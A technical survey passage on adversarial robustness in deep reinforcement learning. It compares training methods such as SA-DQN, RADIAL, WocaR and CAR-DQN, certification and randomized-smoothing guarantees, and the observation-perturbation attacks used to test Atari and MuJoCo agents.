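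The evidence on Freeway is contradictory. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) reports that SA-DQN scored 30 there under the usual gradient attack at 1/255 but only 20.1 under PA-AD, which uses a trained attacker. But Li and colleagues computed bounds showing that no perturbation up to that size could change any of their agent's actions on Freeway, so no such attack could lower its score. The two tests must have differed in the agent or the game's settings. A difference in settings is plausible because *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* notes that SA-DQN was developed on a simpler configuration of the Atari games than the traditional one.

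## Can the penalty target only the changes that cost return?

SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN do not penalize a change of action more heavily when it loses more return. In Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way is harmless while the ball is on the far side of the screen, but it loses a point when the ball is about to arrive. One bound on lost return multiplies the change in each state by that state's Q-spread, so the penalty could be weighted by Q-spread too.

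Weighting the penalty may not be enough. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun et al., 2022) describes two agents that both get home safely when their observations are unperturbed, but one walks close past a bomb. Their policies can be equally smooth, yet even a slight change of direction is fatal for the agent near the bomb. To make that agent robust, training would have to change its route.

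### RADIAL for discrete actions

RADIAL, the method by Oikarinen and colleagues that trains on interval bounds, weights each possible change of action by the value it would lose. For a stored transition with state s and action a, IBP computes a lower limit Q_low and an upper limit Q_up for every Q-value over the ball B(s). The adversarial loss of RADIAL-DQN for that transition is

sum over actions y of gap(y) · max( 0, Q_up(s, y) − Q_low(s, a) + ½ · gap(y) )

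where gap(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) is how much worse y is than a at the true state. The other factor is the overlap. It measures how far the upper limit for y reaches above the lower limit for a, plus a margin of half the gap. Training treats the gap as a constant, since otherwise the network could reduce the loss by giving all actions the same Q-value.

Suppose the agent chose "up" in a state where the Q-values are 3.0 for "up", 2.9 for "stay" and 1.0 for "down", and the limits lie 0.6 above and below each value. The lower limit for "up" is then 2.4.

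| Rival action | Upper limit | Gap | Overlap with margin | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 3.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 − 2.4 + 0.05 = 1.15 | 0.115 |
| Down | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 − 2.4 + 1.0 = 0.2 | 0.4 |

"Down" contributes more than three times as much as "stay", even though its interval does not reach that of "up". With the same limits, SA-DQN's hinge would act only on "stay", because it penalizes only the rival with the largest possible lead. It would therefore penalize a change that lowers return by 0.1 but not one that lowers it by 2.0.

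The margin also scales with the gap. If the limits lie a distance h above and below each Q-value, a rival action adds to the loss only when h exceeds a quarter of its gap. Accurate Q-values can therefore satisfy the margin once the intervals are narrow enough, and the loss is zero at ε = 0. Accurate Q-values may not satisfy SA-DQN's fixed margin, even when the intervals are narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues compared predicted and actual returns during an episode of Freeway and found that SA-DQN's Q-values were consistently too high and had larger errors than RADIAL-DQN's.

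RADIAL-DQN starts from a plain DQN agent trained for 6 million steps. It then trains for another 4.5 million steps on 0.8 times the DQN loss plus 0.2 times the adversarial loss, which corresponds to a penalty weight κ of 0.25. The table shows the returns that agents trained at 1/255 get under the usual ten-step gradient attack.

| Game and method | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
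| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

RADIAL-DQN's gain over SA-DQN is modest at 1/255 but much larger on RoadRunner at perturbation sizes that neither agent trained for. RADIAL-DQN also took 17 hours to train, compared with 35 for SA-DQN.

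Part of the saving comes from using plain IBP. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained SA-DQN with plain IBP bounds, it scored 0 on BankHeist even without an attack, although it played Pong perfectly. RADIAL-DQN did well with plain IBP bounds, and tighter bounds did not help it on BankHeist or RoadRunner. A plausible reason is that loose bounds create many false overlaps, which do little harm if the loss gives most of them a small weight.

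The results depend heavily on the loss's margin, which Oikarinen and colleagues set to half the gap for simplicity and did not tune. On RoadRunner, the clean return fell from 44,495 to 20,385 with a margin of a quarter of the gap, and to 4,870 with three quarters. The loss also protects the stored action a, which the agent may have taken at random to explore. If a is the worst action, every gap is zero and the transition adds nothing to the loss. A symmetric version of the loss, which also covers actions better than a, raised the return on BankHeist at 5/255 from 1,183 to 1,305 but lowered the clean return on RoadRunner to 34,905.

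### RADIAL for continuous actions

A policy network for continuous actions does not output a separate value for each action, so there are no intervals to compare. RADIAL-PPO instead minimizes an upper bound on the whole PPO loss. In place of the usual ratio r of new to old probability, the adversarial loss uses r̂, the worst ratio that any observation in the ball could produce:

− average of min( r̂ · A, clip(r̂, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

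where A is again the advantage and r̂ uses a lower bound on the new probability if A is positive or zero, and an upper bound if A is negative. Training on this loss makes good actions likely and bad actions unlikely for every observation in the ball.

For a Gaussian policy, IBP bounds how far the mean can move. An action is least probable under the mean within those bounds that is farthest from it, and most probable under the nearest. Suppose σ is 0.5, the agent took action 0.5, and the mean is 0.1 at the true state but could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4 inside the ball. Before any update, the ordinary ratio is 1. The worst ratio is 0.52 if the action was good and 1.35 if it was bad.

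This possible shift raises the loss by 0.97 when the advantage is 2 but by only 0.0097 when it is 0.02, while SA-PPO's penalty would be the same in both cases. However, the weight comes from the action the agent sampled, not the one an attack would trigger. If the agent never tries a disastrous action, the loss contains no information about how bad it is.

Oikarinen and colleagues gave the ordinary and adversarial losses equal weight and compared RADIAL-PPO with SA-PPO under an attack that searches for the largest change in the policy. On Walker2d, with ε = 0.075, RADIAL-PPO earned 4,475 under attack and 5,252 without it, while SA-PPO earned 3,264 and 3,776. On Hopper, returns under attack were nearly equal, at 3,252 for RADIAL-PPO and 3,165 for SA-PPO.

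The results on HalfCheetah were less favorable to both methods. At half the perturbation size used in training, plain PPO earned a return of 5,179 under attack, more than RADIAL-PPO's 4,480 or SA-PPO's 4,179. At the full size of 0.15, plain PPO fell to 1,484, and SA-PPO's 4,173 was slightly better than RADIAL-PPO's 4,009.

RADIAL-PPO also works with discrete actions and larger image networks. On Fruitbot, a ProcGen game with computer-generated levels, it scored as well as plain PPO on unseen levels without an attack. Under a 5/255 attack on those levels, it still scored 25.8, while plain PPO dropped to 8.5. Robust training hurt performance more on Jumper, where it reduced the clean score on the training levels from 8.7 to 6.6.

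### Extending RADIAL-DQN to larger perturbations

RADIAL-DQN achieved a perfect score of 21 in Pong at 5/255 when the adversarial search used ten gradient steps. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) used 30 steps and reduced the score to −17.7. They then extended the method to larger perturbations by raising ε in stages.

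Raising ε by itself worked poorly, because after one failed training run the next stage can start from a damaged agent. The curriculum increases ε by 1/255 per stage and starts each stage from the best agent of the previous one. If an agent's clean return falls below a threshold, the algorithm repeats the stage, up to three runs in total. On BankHeist, the resulting agent earned 1,224 at ε = 10/255, almost the same as its clean return of 1,226. Raising ε from 1/255 to 10/255 can take up to 27 runs of 4.5 million frames each.

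At 15/255 this agent's return dropped to 229. Wu and Vorobeychik attribute RADIAL's limits at large ε to loose interval bounds, so they replaced the bounds with a search for perturbed observations that would trigger the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state, whereas a standard attack only tries to change the action. The search takes a single gradient step from a random starting point, and the algorithm stores the result for reuse. Continuing the BankHeist curriculum with these perturbations raised the return at 15/255 to 962.

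In Pong, agents trained this way from an initial RADIAL-DQN agent scored almost perfectly under attacks of 25/255, about a tenth of the brightness range. A simple curriculum with one run per stage and the same search produced a very poor agent. Training on attacked observations can evidently work for DQN if each stage starts from an agent that is already robust to slightly smaller attacks.

Some of the agents trained with interval bounds appeared robust but were not. On Pong, their gradients were close to zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack had no direction to follow even where a damaging perturbation existed. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore reported the lowest return across four attacks, two of which tried 1,000 random starting points.

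### WocaR: estimating the worst case without an attacker

RADIAL's weights come from ordinary Q-values and advantages, which are calculated as if nothing will perturb later observations, so an action that leads past the bomb can look as good as one that avoids it. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) instead trains an attacker as a second reinforcement learning agent, and the two agents learn in turn. PA-ATLA uses the same procedure with a stronger attacker. Training the second agent can double the amount of training needed.

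Liang and colleagues avoid the attacker in their method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning). They train a second critic, Q̲, to estimate the return if the strongest adversary perturbs every later observation. Its Bellman update is

Q̲(s, a) ← average over next states s′ of [ r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q̲(s′, a′) ]

where A(s′) contains every action that the policy would choose for some observation in B(s′). Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions at this point, whereas WocaR assumes that the adversary picks the worst action it can trigger.

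Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state where staying in lane has a worst-case value of 10, braking 9 and swerving −50. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 · 9 = 9.91 if perturbations can trigger only the first two actions, but −48.5 if they can also trigger swerving. The critic therefore gives a low value to any action that leads to a state where a perturbation can cause a crash.

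With exact updates, the estimates converge to the true worst-case values, as in the three-state example. In practice, the critic learns from stored transitions, and A(s′) comes from a convex relaxation, which can make the estimate too pessimistic. For continuous actions, WocaR searches the range of possible means with 50 steps of gradient descent, which can miss the minimum and make the estimate too optimistic. On Walker2d and Ant, the estimates followed the trend of the return under the strongest available attack.

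WocaR uses this critic to change what the policy aims for. In the PPO version, it adds a multiple of Q̲(s, a) to each action's advantage, so the agent learns to avoid actions that leave it vulnerable later. It also keeps SA-PPO's smoothness penalty but multiplies it by a state weight:

average over visited states of w(s) · [ max over ŝ in B(s) of KL(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)) ], with w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

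This weight is the Q-spread from the bound on lost return. When Liang and colleagues computed it for a DQN agent playing Pong, the ball was close to the agent's paddle in the state with the highest weight.

WocaR gives each state a single weight, which is cruder than RADIAL's weight for each action. If one action in a state is disastrous, WocaR heavily penalizes every change in that state, including a switch between two equally good actions. PPO has no ordinary Q-values, so the PPO version uses V(s) minus the lowest Q̲(s, a). That difference includes losses from later attacks, so it can be large even in a state where the current choice hardly matters.

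The DQN version trains one network to estimate ordinary Q-values, one to estimate worst-case values and a third to choose actions. The third network's targets mix the two kinds of value, and the weight on the worst-case value rises from zero to a half during training. The pseudocode applies this weight to the ordinary value instead, which would train the third network only on worst-case values at the start.

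In the table, the number before the slash is the clean return, and the number after it is the lowest return under random noise and four attacks, two of which use trained attackers. The figures come from Liang and colleagues, who for each method trained 30 agents and reported one with medium performance.

| Task | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | PA-ATLA | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 / 856 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
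| Walker2d | 4,487 / 1,042 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
| Ant | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,076 / 1,544 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

WocaR-PPO had the highest return under attack on all four tasks, well above SA-PPO's. Its clean return was lower than SA-PPO's only on Hopper and Walker2d. On Hopper it trained for 2 million steps in 2.3 hours, while PA-ATLA needed 5 million steps and 5.2 hours. RADIAL-PPO also depended on longer training, and its clean return on Walker2d fell from 5,251 to 2,143 when it trained for only 2 million steps.

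Liang and colleagues describe WocaR's network as an LSTM, which can combine past observations, but plain PPO's as an ordinary feed-forward network. If SA-PPO also lacked memory, some of the difference between its results and WocaR's may come from the network.

Their ablation experiments isolate the effect of the weighting better. Adding w(s) to SA-PPO made it more robust on all four tasks, and removing it from WocaR made WocaR less robust. But even without any smoothness penalty, WocaR still did better than ATLA and PA-ATLA, and Liang and colleagues credit most of its advantage to the worst-case values in the policy update. Steering the agent away from dangerous states therefore seems to help more than weighting the penalty by value. On Walker2d, for instance, the WocaR agent learned to walk with its body lowered, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg.

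On RoadRunner at 3/255, WocaR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN both earned about 38,600 under the gradient attack, nearly twice as much as SA-DQN. Under PA-AD, an attacker trained to minimize return, WocaR-DQN's return fell to 8,239, SA-DQN's to 5,516 and RADIAL-DQN's to 1,290, and returns varied by several thousand points between episodes. RADIAL-DQN's advantage over SA-DQN therefore did not hold against this attacker. WocaR-DQN took about 18 hours to train, almost the same as RADIAL-DQN.

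### CAR-DQN: the largest error instead of the average

RADIAL and WocaR add a robustness term to an ordinary training loss. Li and colleagues instead argue that the problem is the ordinary loss itself. It averages the errors in the Q-values over many states, and this average can be tiny even if the policy fails near every state.

Suppose states lie on a line from 0 to 1, the right action is always worth 1 more than the wrong one, and an adversary can shift the state the agent observes by up to ε = 0.05. The network's Q-values are exact except in ten spikes, centered at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. Each spike is 0.0001 wide, and inside it the network overestimates the wrong action by 1.1. The average error for that action is only 0.0011, and without an attack the agent chooses wrongly in 0.1% of states. But every state is within 0.05 of a spike, so the adversary can trigger the wrong action in all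 of them. Narrower spikes would reduce the average error further without making the agent any safer. Averaging squared errors has the same flaw.

The largest error, by contrast, is 1.1 no matter how narrow the spikes are. If training could push this error below 0.5, the right action would have the higher Q-value in every state and the attack would fail. Some fragile states remain where the best action itself changes, even if the largest error is very small. In the example Li and colleagues use for their proof, those states form a strip about 2ε wide.

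The theorem shows that such fragile Q-functions can exist but does not show that training produces them. A neural network cannot form arbitrarily narrow spikes unless its output is arbitrarily steep. Still, a DQN agent that plays Pong perfectly but loses every point after one-level changes in brightness behaves much like the example.

Training cannot measure the error in the Q-values directly, because the true values are unknown. It can measure the Bellman error, the difference between a Q-value and its target, and the largest Bellman error limits the largest error in the Q-values:

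largest error in Q ≤ largest Bellman error / (1 − γ)

This follows because a Q-value can be wrong by its own Bellman error plus γ times the error in the next state's value. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing that every Q-value is within 0.5 of its true value would require a Bellman error below 0.005 everywhere. A small average Bellman error gives no comparable guarantee in general.

Checking every state is impossible, so CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN) minimizes a practical substitute. For a batch of stored transitions i, the loss is

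sum over i of αᵢ · [ max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of | rᵢ + γ · max over a′ of Q̄(sᵢ′, a′) − Q(ŝ, aᵢ) | ]

where Q̄ is the slowly updated copy of the network that DQN uses for its targets. The inner maximum finds the observation in the ball where the Q-value is farthest from the target. The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(errorᵢ/λ), so transitions with larger errors count more. For three transitions with errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, the weights are 0.22, 0.24 and 0.54 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, the largest error gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

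This loss replaces the DQN loss and has no separate penalty weight κ. It trains the network to output the same correct Q-value throughout the ball, so unlike SA-DQN, it does not reinforce whatever action the network currently prefers. It also allows harmless changes of action. If two actions are almost equally good, small errors can reverse their ranking, but the value lost is at most twice the largest error in the Q-values.

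The target still comes from the true state, because the environment never runs from ŝ. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting mismatch is at most proportional to ε when rewards and transitions vary smoothly. Where the true value drops sharply inside the ball, the loss trains the network towards a wrong value. The theory behind CAR-DQN assumes that perturbations never change the best action, which excludes the most serious case.

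Li and colleagues trained two versions of CAR-DQN from the same plain DQN agent, one with a gradient search and one with IBP. In the table, the number before the slash is the clean return, and the number after it is the return under a ten-step attack at 1/255. The IBP version's Freeway and RoadRunner figures come from the paper's ablation experiments.

| Game | SA-DQN, search | CAR-DQN, search | SA-DQN, bounds | CAR-DQN, bounds |
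|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.6 / 23.4 | 34.0 / 33.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,249 / 966 | 1,307 / 1,243 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 1,350 / 1,348 |
| RoadRunner | 33,380 / 20,482 | 49,700 / 43,286 | 46,372 / 44,960 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

The version with search improved most. On RoadRunner, it more than doubled the attacked return of SA-DQN with search and raised the clean return by about 16,000 points. The version with bounds had only a small lead over other value-based methods. On BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN earned 1,342 under attack and WocaR-DQN earned 1,312. Training took about 14 hours, compared with 27 for SA-DQN, 12 for RADIAL-DQN and 20 for WocaR-DQN. The comparison used two gradient-based attacks and a certification rate, but not the kind of trained attacker that greatly reduced RADIAL-DQN's return.

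The experiments support the search inside each ball more clearly than the emphasis on the worst transitions. On RoadRunner, DQN agents trained on the average or squared Bellman error without that search scored 0 under attack. Adding the search, with all transitions weighted equally, raised the return under attack to 36,760. Setting λ to 1 raised it further to 48,230, but using only the transition with the largest error gave 24,540, apparently because training ignored most of the data. If typical errors are well below 1, a λ of 1 gives nearly equal weights, so the best version may be closer to an average over states than the theory suggests.

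In a 2025 extension, Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to algorithms that train a policy directly. They show that the objectives of PPO and REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, amount to reducing a kind of average difference between two probability distributions. They argue that robustness requires reducing the largest difference, as it does with Q-values. Their CAR-PPO algorithm updates the policy with an approximate gradient of that largest difference.

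## What can be certified about a trained agent?

A certificate is a proof that covers every observation in the perturbation ball. Testing an agent with attacks is weaker evidence, because a better attack might succeed where others failed. Some certificates prove that no perturbation can change the action in a given state. Others bound how far the action can move or how low the return can fall. Users mostly care about the return, but a bound on the actions rarely implies a useful bound on the return.

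### Actions that cannot change

A DQN agent's action is certified if a convex relaxation proves that no other action can have a higher Q-value anywhere in the ball. The action certification rate is the share of steps in the test episodes at which the agent's action is certified. The table gives the rates for ε = 1/255, first from Zhang and colleagues' measurements of SA-DQN trained with bounds, then from Oikarinen and colleagues' measurements of SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN.

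| Game | SA-DQN, original test | SA-DQN, re-test | RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Freeway | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 60.2% | 99.4% |

An action that cannot be certified may still be stable. The version of SA-DQN trained with a gradient search had a certification rate of 0% in all four games, but it scored a perfect 21 in Pong under attack. Its training does nothing to keep the bounds tight, so they can be too loose to certify even a stable action.

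A high certification rate does not imply a good policy. An agent that always took the same action would have a rate of 100%. On Freeway, SA-DQN had every action certified and scored 30, while RADIAL-DQN had slightly fewer certified and scored 33.

The rates cover only the states that the agent visited in the test episodes. Games start from random conditions, and Zhang and colleagues note that checking every possible start is impractical. Certificates for image classifiers are similarly limited, usually to a particular set of test images. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defense" because the training it describes cannot provide certificates for unseen data.

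### Limits on how far an action can move

In continuous control, almost any perturbation changes the action a little, so a useful certificate limits the size of the change. Bounds on the policy network give a lower and an upper limit for each action coordinate over the whole perturbation ball. Zhang and colleagues report the width of this interval, averaged over coordinates and 50 episodes. Actions lie between −1 and 1, so a width of 2 would mean that the bounds exclude no possible action.

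| Task | Plain DDPG | SA-DDPG, trained with bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.386 | 0.057 |
| Hopper | 1.448 | 0.025 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.992 | 0.787 |
| Reacher | 1.054 | 0.142 |
| Walker2d | 0.821 | 0.050 |

The penalty reduced the certified width by a factor of 7 or more on every task except InvertedPendulum. The plain agents' widths were computed with CROWN, a tighter bounding method than the interval bounds used for SA-DDPG. Even so, part of the plain agents' width may reflect loose bounds rather than real sensitivity.

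These widths do not predict how well an agent withstands attack. SA-DDPG lost 62% of its return under the strongest attack on Hopper, where its width was smallest, and lost nothing on InvertedPendulum, where its width was largest. Hopper's one-legged robot may fall after a few slightly wrong torques, and an average width can hide the states where the action moves much further.

For PPO, the corresponding certificate is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the action distributions at the true and perturbed observations. With the SA-PPO penalty, this bound was 0.12 on Hopper, 0.10 on Walker2d and 3.5 on Humanoid. For plain PPO, it was about 32 on both Hopper and Walker2d, and 925,140 on Humanoid. SA-PPO's bounds correspond to shifts in the mean action of about 0.5, 0.4 and 2.7 standard deviations, respectively.

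Those figures are a large improvement, but even the value on Hopper is about 600 times too high for the theoretical bound on lost return to be informative at γ = 0.99. Zhang and colleagues note that a larger penalty weight would tighten the certificate but reduce performance.

### From actions to return

If the bounds certify every action in an episode, no perturbation within the ball can change that episode's return. SA-DQN's test episodes in Pong meet this condition. A single uncertified step removes the guarantee, because one different action early on can lead the agent to very different states later.

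Finding the worst return would then require trying every action that a perturbation might trigger. With n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each, there are up to mⁿ trajectories. Zhang and colleagues print this number as nᵐ, which greatly understates the difficulty. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and two possible actions at each uncertified one. At BankHeist's rate, 16 steps are uncertified, which gives 65,536 trajectories. At RoadRunner's rate, 525 are uncertified, which gives about 10¹⁵⁸. The misprinted formula would give only 275,625 for RoadRunner, few enough for a computer to try them all.

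Even this calculation assumes that the certification rate stays the same after an action changes, but the new trajectory may pass through states where far fewer actions are certified.

In continuous control, as with SA-DDPG, the effect of a slightly different torque on the reward and the next state is usually too complex to bound. Even a bound would leave a set of possible next states, and the analysis would have to consider the perturbation ball around each one, then repeat this at every later step.

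### The greedy worst-case score

For agents with discrete actions, Oikarinen and colleagues define an absolute worst-case reward, the lowest return over all action sequences that the bounds cannot exclude. It is a true lower bound if both the policy and the environment are deterministic, but computing it takes exponential time. Their greedy worst-case score is the return from only one sequence, in which the agent always takes the action it rates lowest among those the bounds cannot exclude.

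If the limits on the Q-values are 4 to 6 for "left", 3 to 5 for "right" and 1 to 2 for "stop", the highest lower limit is 4, for "left". Some perturbation might give "right" a higher Q-value than "left", because its upper limit is 5, but "stop" cannot exceed 2, so the test makes the agent go right. The computation grows only linearly with the length of the episode.

The score can be too low if the bounds are loose, or too high if the greedy choice misses a worse sequence of actions. The agent's Q-values don't account for later attacks, so an action that looks only slightly bad may lead to a state where the adversary can do far more damage. The test can miss that damage because it follows a different path.

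To check the greedy score, Oikarinen and colleagues also computed the absolute version for the opening of Freeway, testing whether the agent earned its first point within 80 steps. The two scores agreed in every episode at three perturbation sizes. At two others, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy score was too optimistic in the remaining 3. This is encouraging, but errors have more chances to accumulate in a full game.

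The greedy score can differ sharply from the certification rate. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN had 60.2% of its actions certified but a greedy score of 0, because the other 40% were enough to make it fail. On Pong, RADIAL-DQN scored a perfect 21 even though about a tenth of its actions were uncertified, apparently because those actions did not matter much.

### Guaranteeing return by adding noise

Randomized smoothing avoids searching through trajectories by adding noise to the agent's observations. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of every observation before the agent acts. A small perturbation is then hard to distinguish from the noise, which limits how much the perturbation can change an episode's outcome.

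The adversary has a budget B for the whole episode. The square root of the sum of ‖εₜ‖² over all steps must not exceed B, where εₜ is the perturbation at step t. The adversary can spread this budget evenly or save it for critical moments, such as when the ball approaches the paddle in Pong.

Suppose the noisy agent achieves some outcome, such as a return of at least 100, with probability p when nobody attacks it. Under any attack within the budget,

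probability of the same outcome ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. An agent that wins 99% of its games without an attack will still win at least 91% if B = σ, and at least 63% if B = 2σ.

Researchers had already proved a similar result for image classifiers, but it does not carry over directly. A classifier's attacker chooses the perturbation without knowing the noise, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has received, which the attacker can use when choosing later perturbations. Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula still holds. The worst case is no worse than that of an attacker who uses the entire budget on one coordinate of the first observation. They also construct a one-step game in which an attack reaches the bound exactly, so a tighter bound would require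 assumptions about the task.

Most tasks have more outcomes than winning and losing. To bound the average return, Kumar and colleagues estimate how often the return reaches each threshold, apply the formula to each probability and add the results. For example, an agent that earns at least 1 point in 99% of episodes and the maximum of 2 points in 95% has an average of 1.94. For B = σ, the guaranteed probabilities under attack are about 91% and 74%, so the average is at least about 1.65.

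*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average return directly by solving an optimization problem. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) addresses objectives that also account for the risk of bad outcomes.

Unlike the action certificates, this guarantee covers the random starting conditions, since p is a probability over whole episodes. It also requires no assumptions about the policy network and works for continuous actions. Kumar and colleagues applied it to a DDPG agent on Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill.

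### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee applies only to the noisy agent, which has to act on noisy observations in training and in use. More noise extends the guarantee to larger budgets but makes the task harder, which lowers p.

Estimating p also takes many episodes. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 for each certificate, which holds with 95% confidence. At their reported speeds, 10,000 episodes take a little over an hour if each is a single round of Pong and 11 to 13 hours if each is a full game. On a physical robot, 10,000 trials would often be impractical.

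In one-round Pong and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the guaranteed return of the noisy agents was higher than the measured return of undefended agents under attack. Attacks on the noisy agents did much less damage than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the certificates were loose or because the attacks were weak.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has scored 21 points. The formula must cover tasks in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows, but each round of Pong is almost a fresh start. An attacker who perturbs each of 21 rounds by the same amount needs a total perturbation √21, or about 4.6, times as large as for one round. The agent cannot tolerate 4.6 times as much noise, so the guarantee becomes worthless.

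The budgets are also small compared with the perturbation balls in the Atari experiments. Changing all 84 × 84 pixels by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 84/255, or about 0.33, which requires a budget of 3.3 over a round of 100 steps. A useful guarantee would need σ at least of that order, but pixel values range from 0 to 1, so the noise would obscure the image. The certificates are therefore more useful against attacks that change few pixels or few frames.

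### How smoothness-trained agents score

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides several certificates and uses randomized smoothing to compare nine ways of training DQN agents, including SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. The adversary can add a perturbation of length ε at every step, for a total budget of ε√H over H steps.

One concerns single actions. CROP averages each Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. The action cannot change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

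σ/2 · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

where q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that all possible Q-values lie between 0 and 1. If they are 0.51 and 0.50, the certified length is only about 0.013σ. More noise increases σ but tends to bring the two averages closer together, so the best noise level depends on the game. This agent also needs many network evaluations for every decision.

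CROP gives lower bounds on the average and median return under attack. The bound on the average is loose: in a game that the noisy agent wins 99% of the time, it guarantees only a 19% chance of winning when ε√H = σ, while the formula by Kumar and colleagues guarantees 91%. The bound on the median is much tighter. When ε√H = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the noisy agent's returns without an attack. CROP's proof assumes a fixed sequence of perturbations, but the theorem by Kumar and colleagues implies the same percentile for an attacker who reacts to the agent.

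CROP can also search the tree of possible trajectories in a deterministic environment. It uses the certified lengths to list the actions that a perturbation could trigger, follows every branch and reports the lowest return. Pruning branches and remembering explored states reduce the computation, but the number of branches can still grow very quickly.

On Freeway, RADIAL-DQN had the best certificates, followed in the tree search by SA-DQN trained with bounds and then SA-DQN trained with a search. On Pong, SA-DQN trained with bounds did best for single actions and in the tree search, while both versions of SA-DQN did best on the median return. The tree search could guarantee a nonzero return on Pong only for small perturbations and little noise.

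Smoothness training and randomized smoothing appear to complement each other. On Freeway, adding more noise steadily improved the certificates of SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, but hardly helped plain DQN or agents trained on noisy or attacked observations. An agent trained to prefer the same action throughout a ball around each observation can presumably tolerate more noise before it plays badly.

The guaranteed returns were often close to what the agents earned under a gradient attack, and the tree search's guarantees matched those returns exactly over a wide range of perturbation sizes. But some agents with the same return under attack had very different certificates. SA-DQN trained with a search did well in CROP even though convex relaxation had certified none of its actions. The two tests use different perturbations, and smoothing changes the policy, but the results suggest that a certification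 rate of 0% can be due more to the bounding method than to the agent.

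## Do the trained agents withstand stronger attacks?

Researchers have no useful guarantee on a simulated robot's return, so they attack the trained agent and measure its return under attack. The result depends heavily on which attack they use. In one comparison on Walker2d, SA-PPO's return was 4,833 under a widely used attack and 997 under another with the same perturbation ball.

### The attacks, from weak to strong

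Random noise is the weakest test. It adds a uniformly random number to each coordinate of the observation, without searching for a harmful change.

The critic attack changes the false observation ŝ in small steps that lower Q(s, π(ŝ)). This Q-value is the critic's estimate of how good the agent's response to ŝ is in the true state s. If the critic is poorly trained, the search moves in the wrong direction.

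The maximal action difference attack (MAD) needs no critic. It searches the perturbation ball for the observation that changes the action distribution most, measured by KL divergence, whether or not the change does harm.

Robust Sarsa (RS) trains a new critic for the finished agent and then runs the critic attack with it. Sarsa is a method for learning the Q-values of a fixed policy from the actions it takes. For each recorded step, with reward r, next state s′ and next action a′, the new critic minimizes

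[ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ · max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

The first part makes the critic's estimates accurate. The second is a smoothness penalty on the critic, with weight λ. Without the penalty, a tiny change in the action could lower the estimate even if the new action is no worse, and the attack would exploit that error instead of finding a bad action.

All of these attacks choose each perturbation as if it were the last. Robust Sarsa's Q-values include later rewards, but only under the assumption that the agent sees true observations from the next step on. In *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) call attackers that look only one step ahead myopic and contrast them with long-horizon attackers, which steer the agent through a damaging sequence of states.

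*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that attacking a fixed agent is an ordinary MDP to build SA-RL, a long-horizon attack. The attacker is a second neural network that takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm clips to the ball. PPO trains the attacker to minimize the agent's total reward. This training doesn't require access to the internals of the agent's network, but it does require many interactions with the agent.

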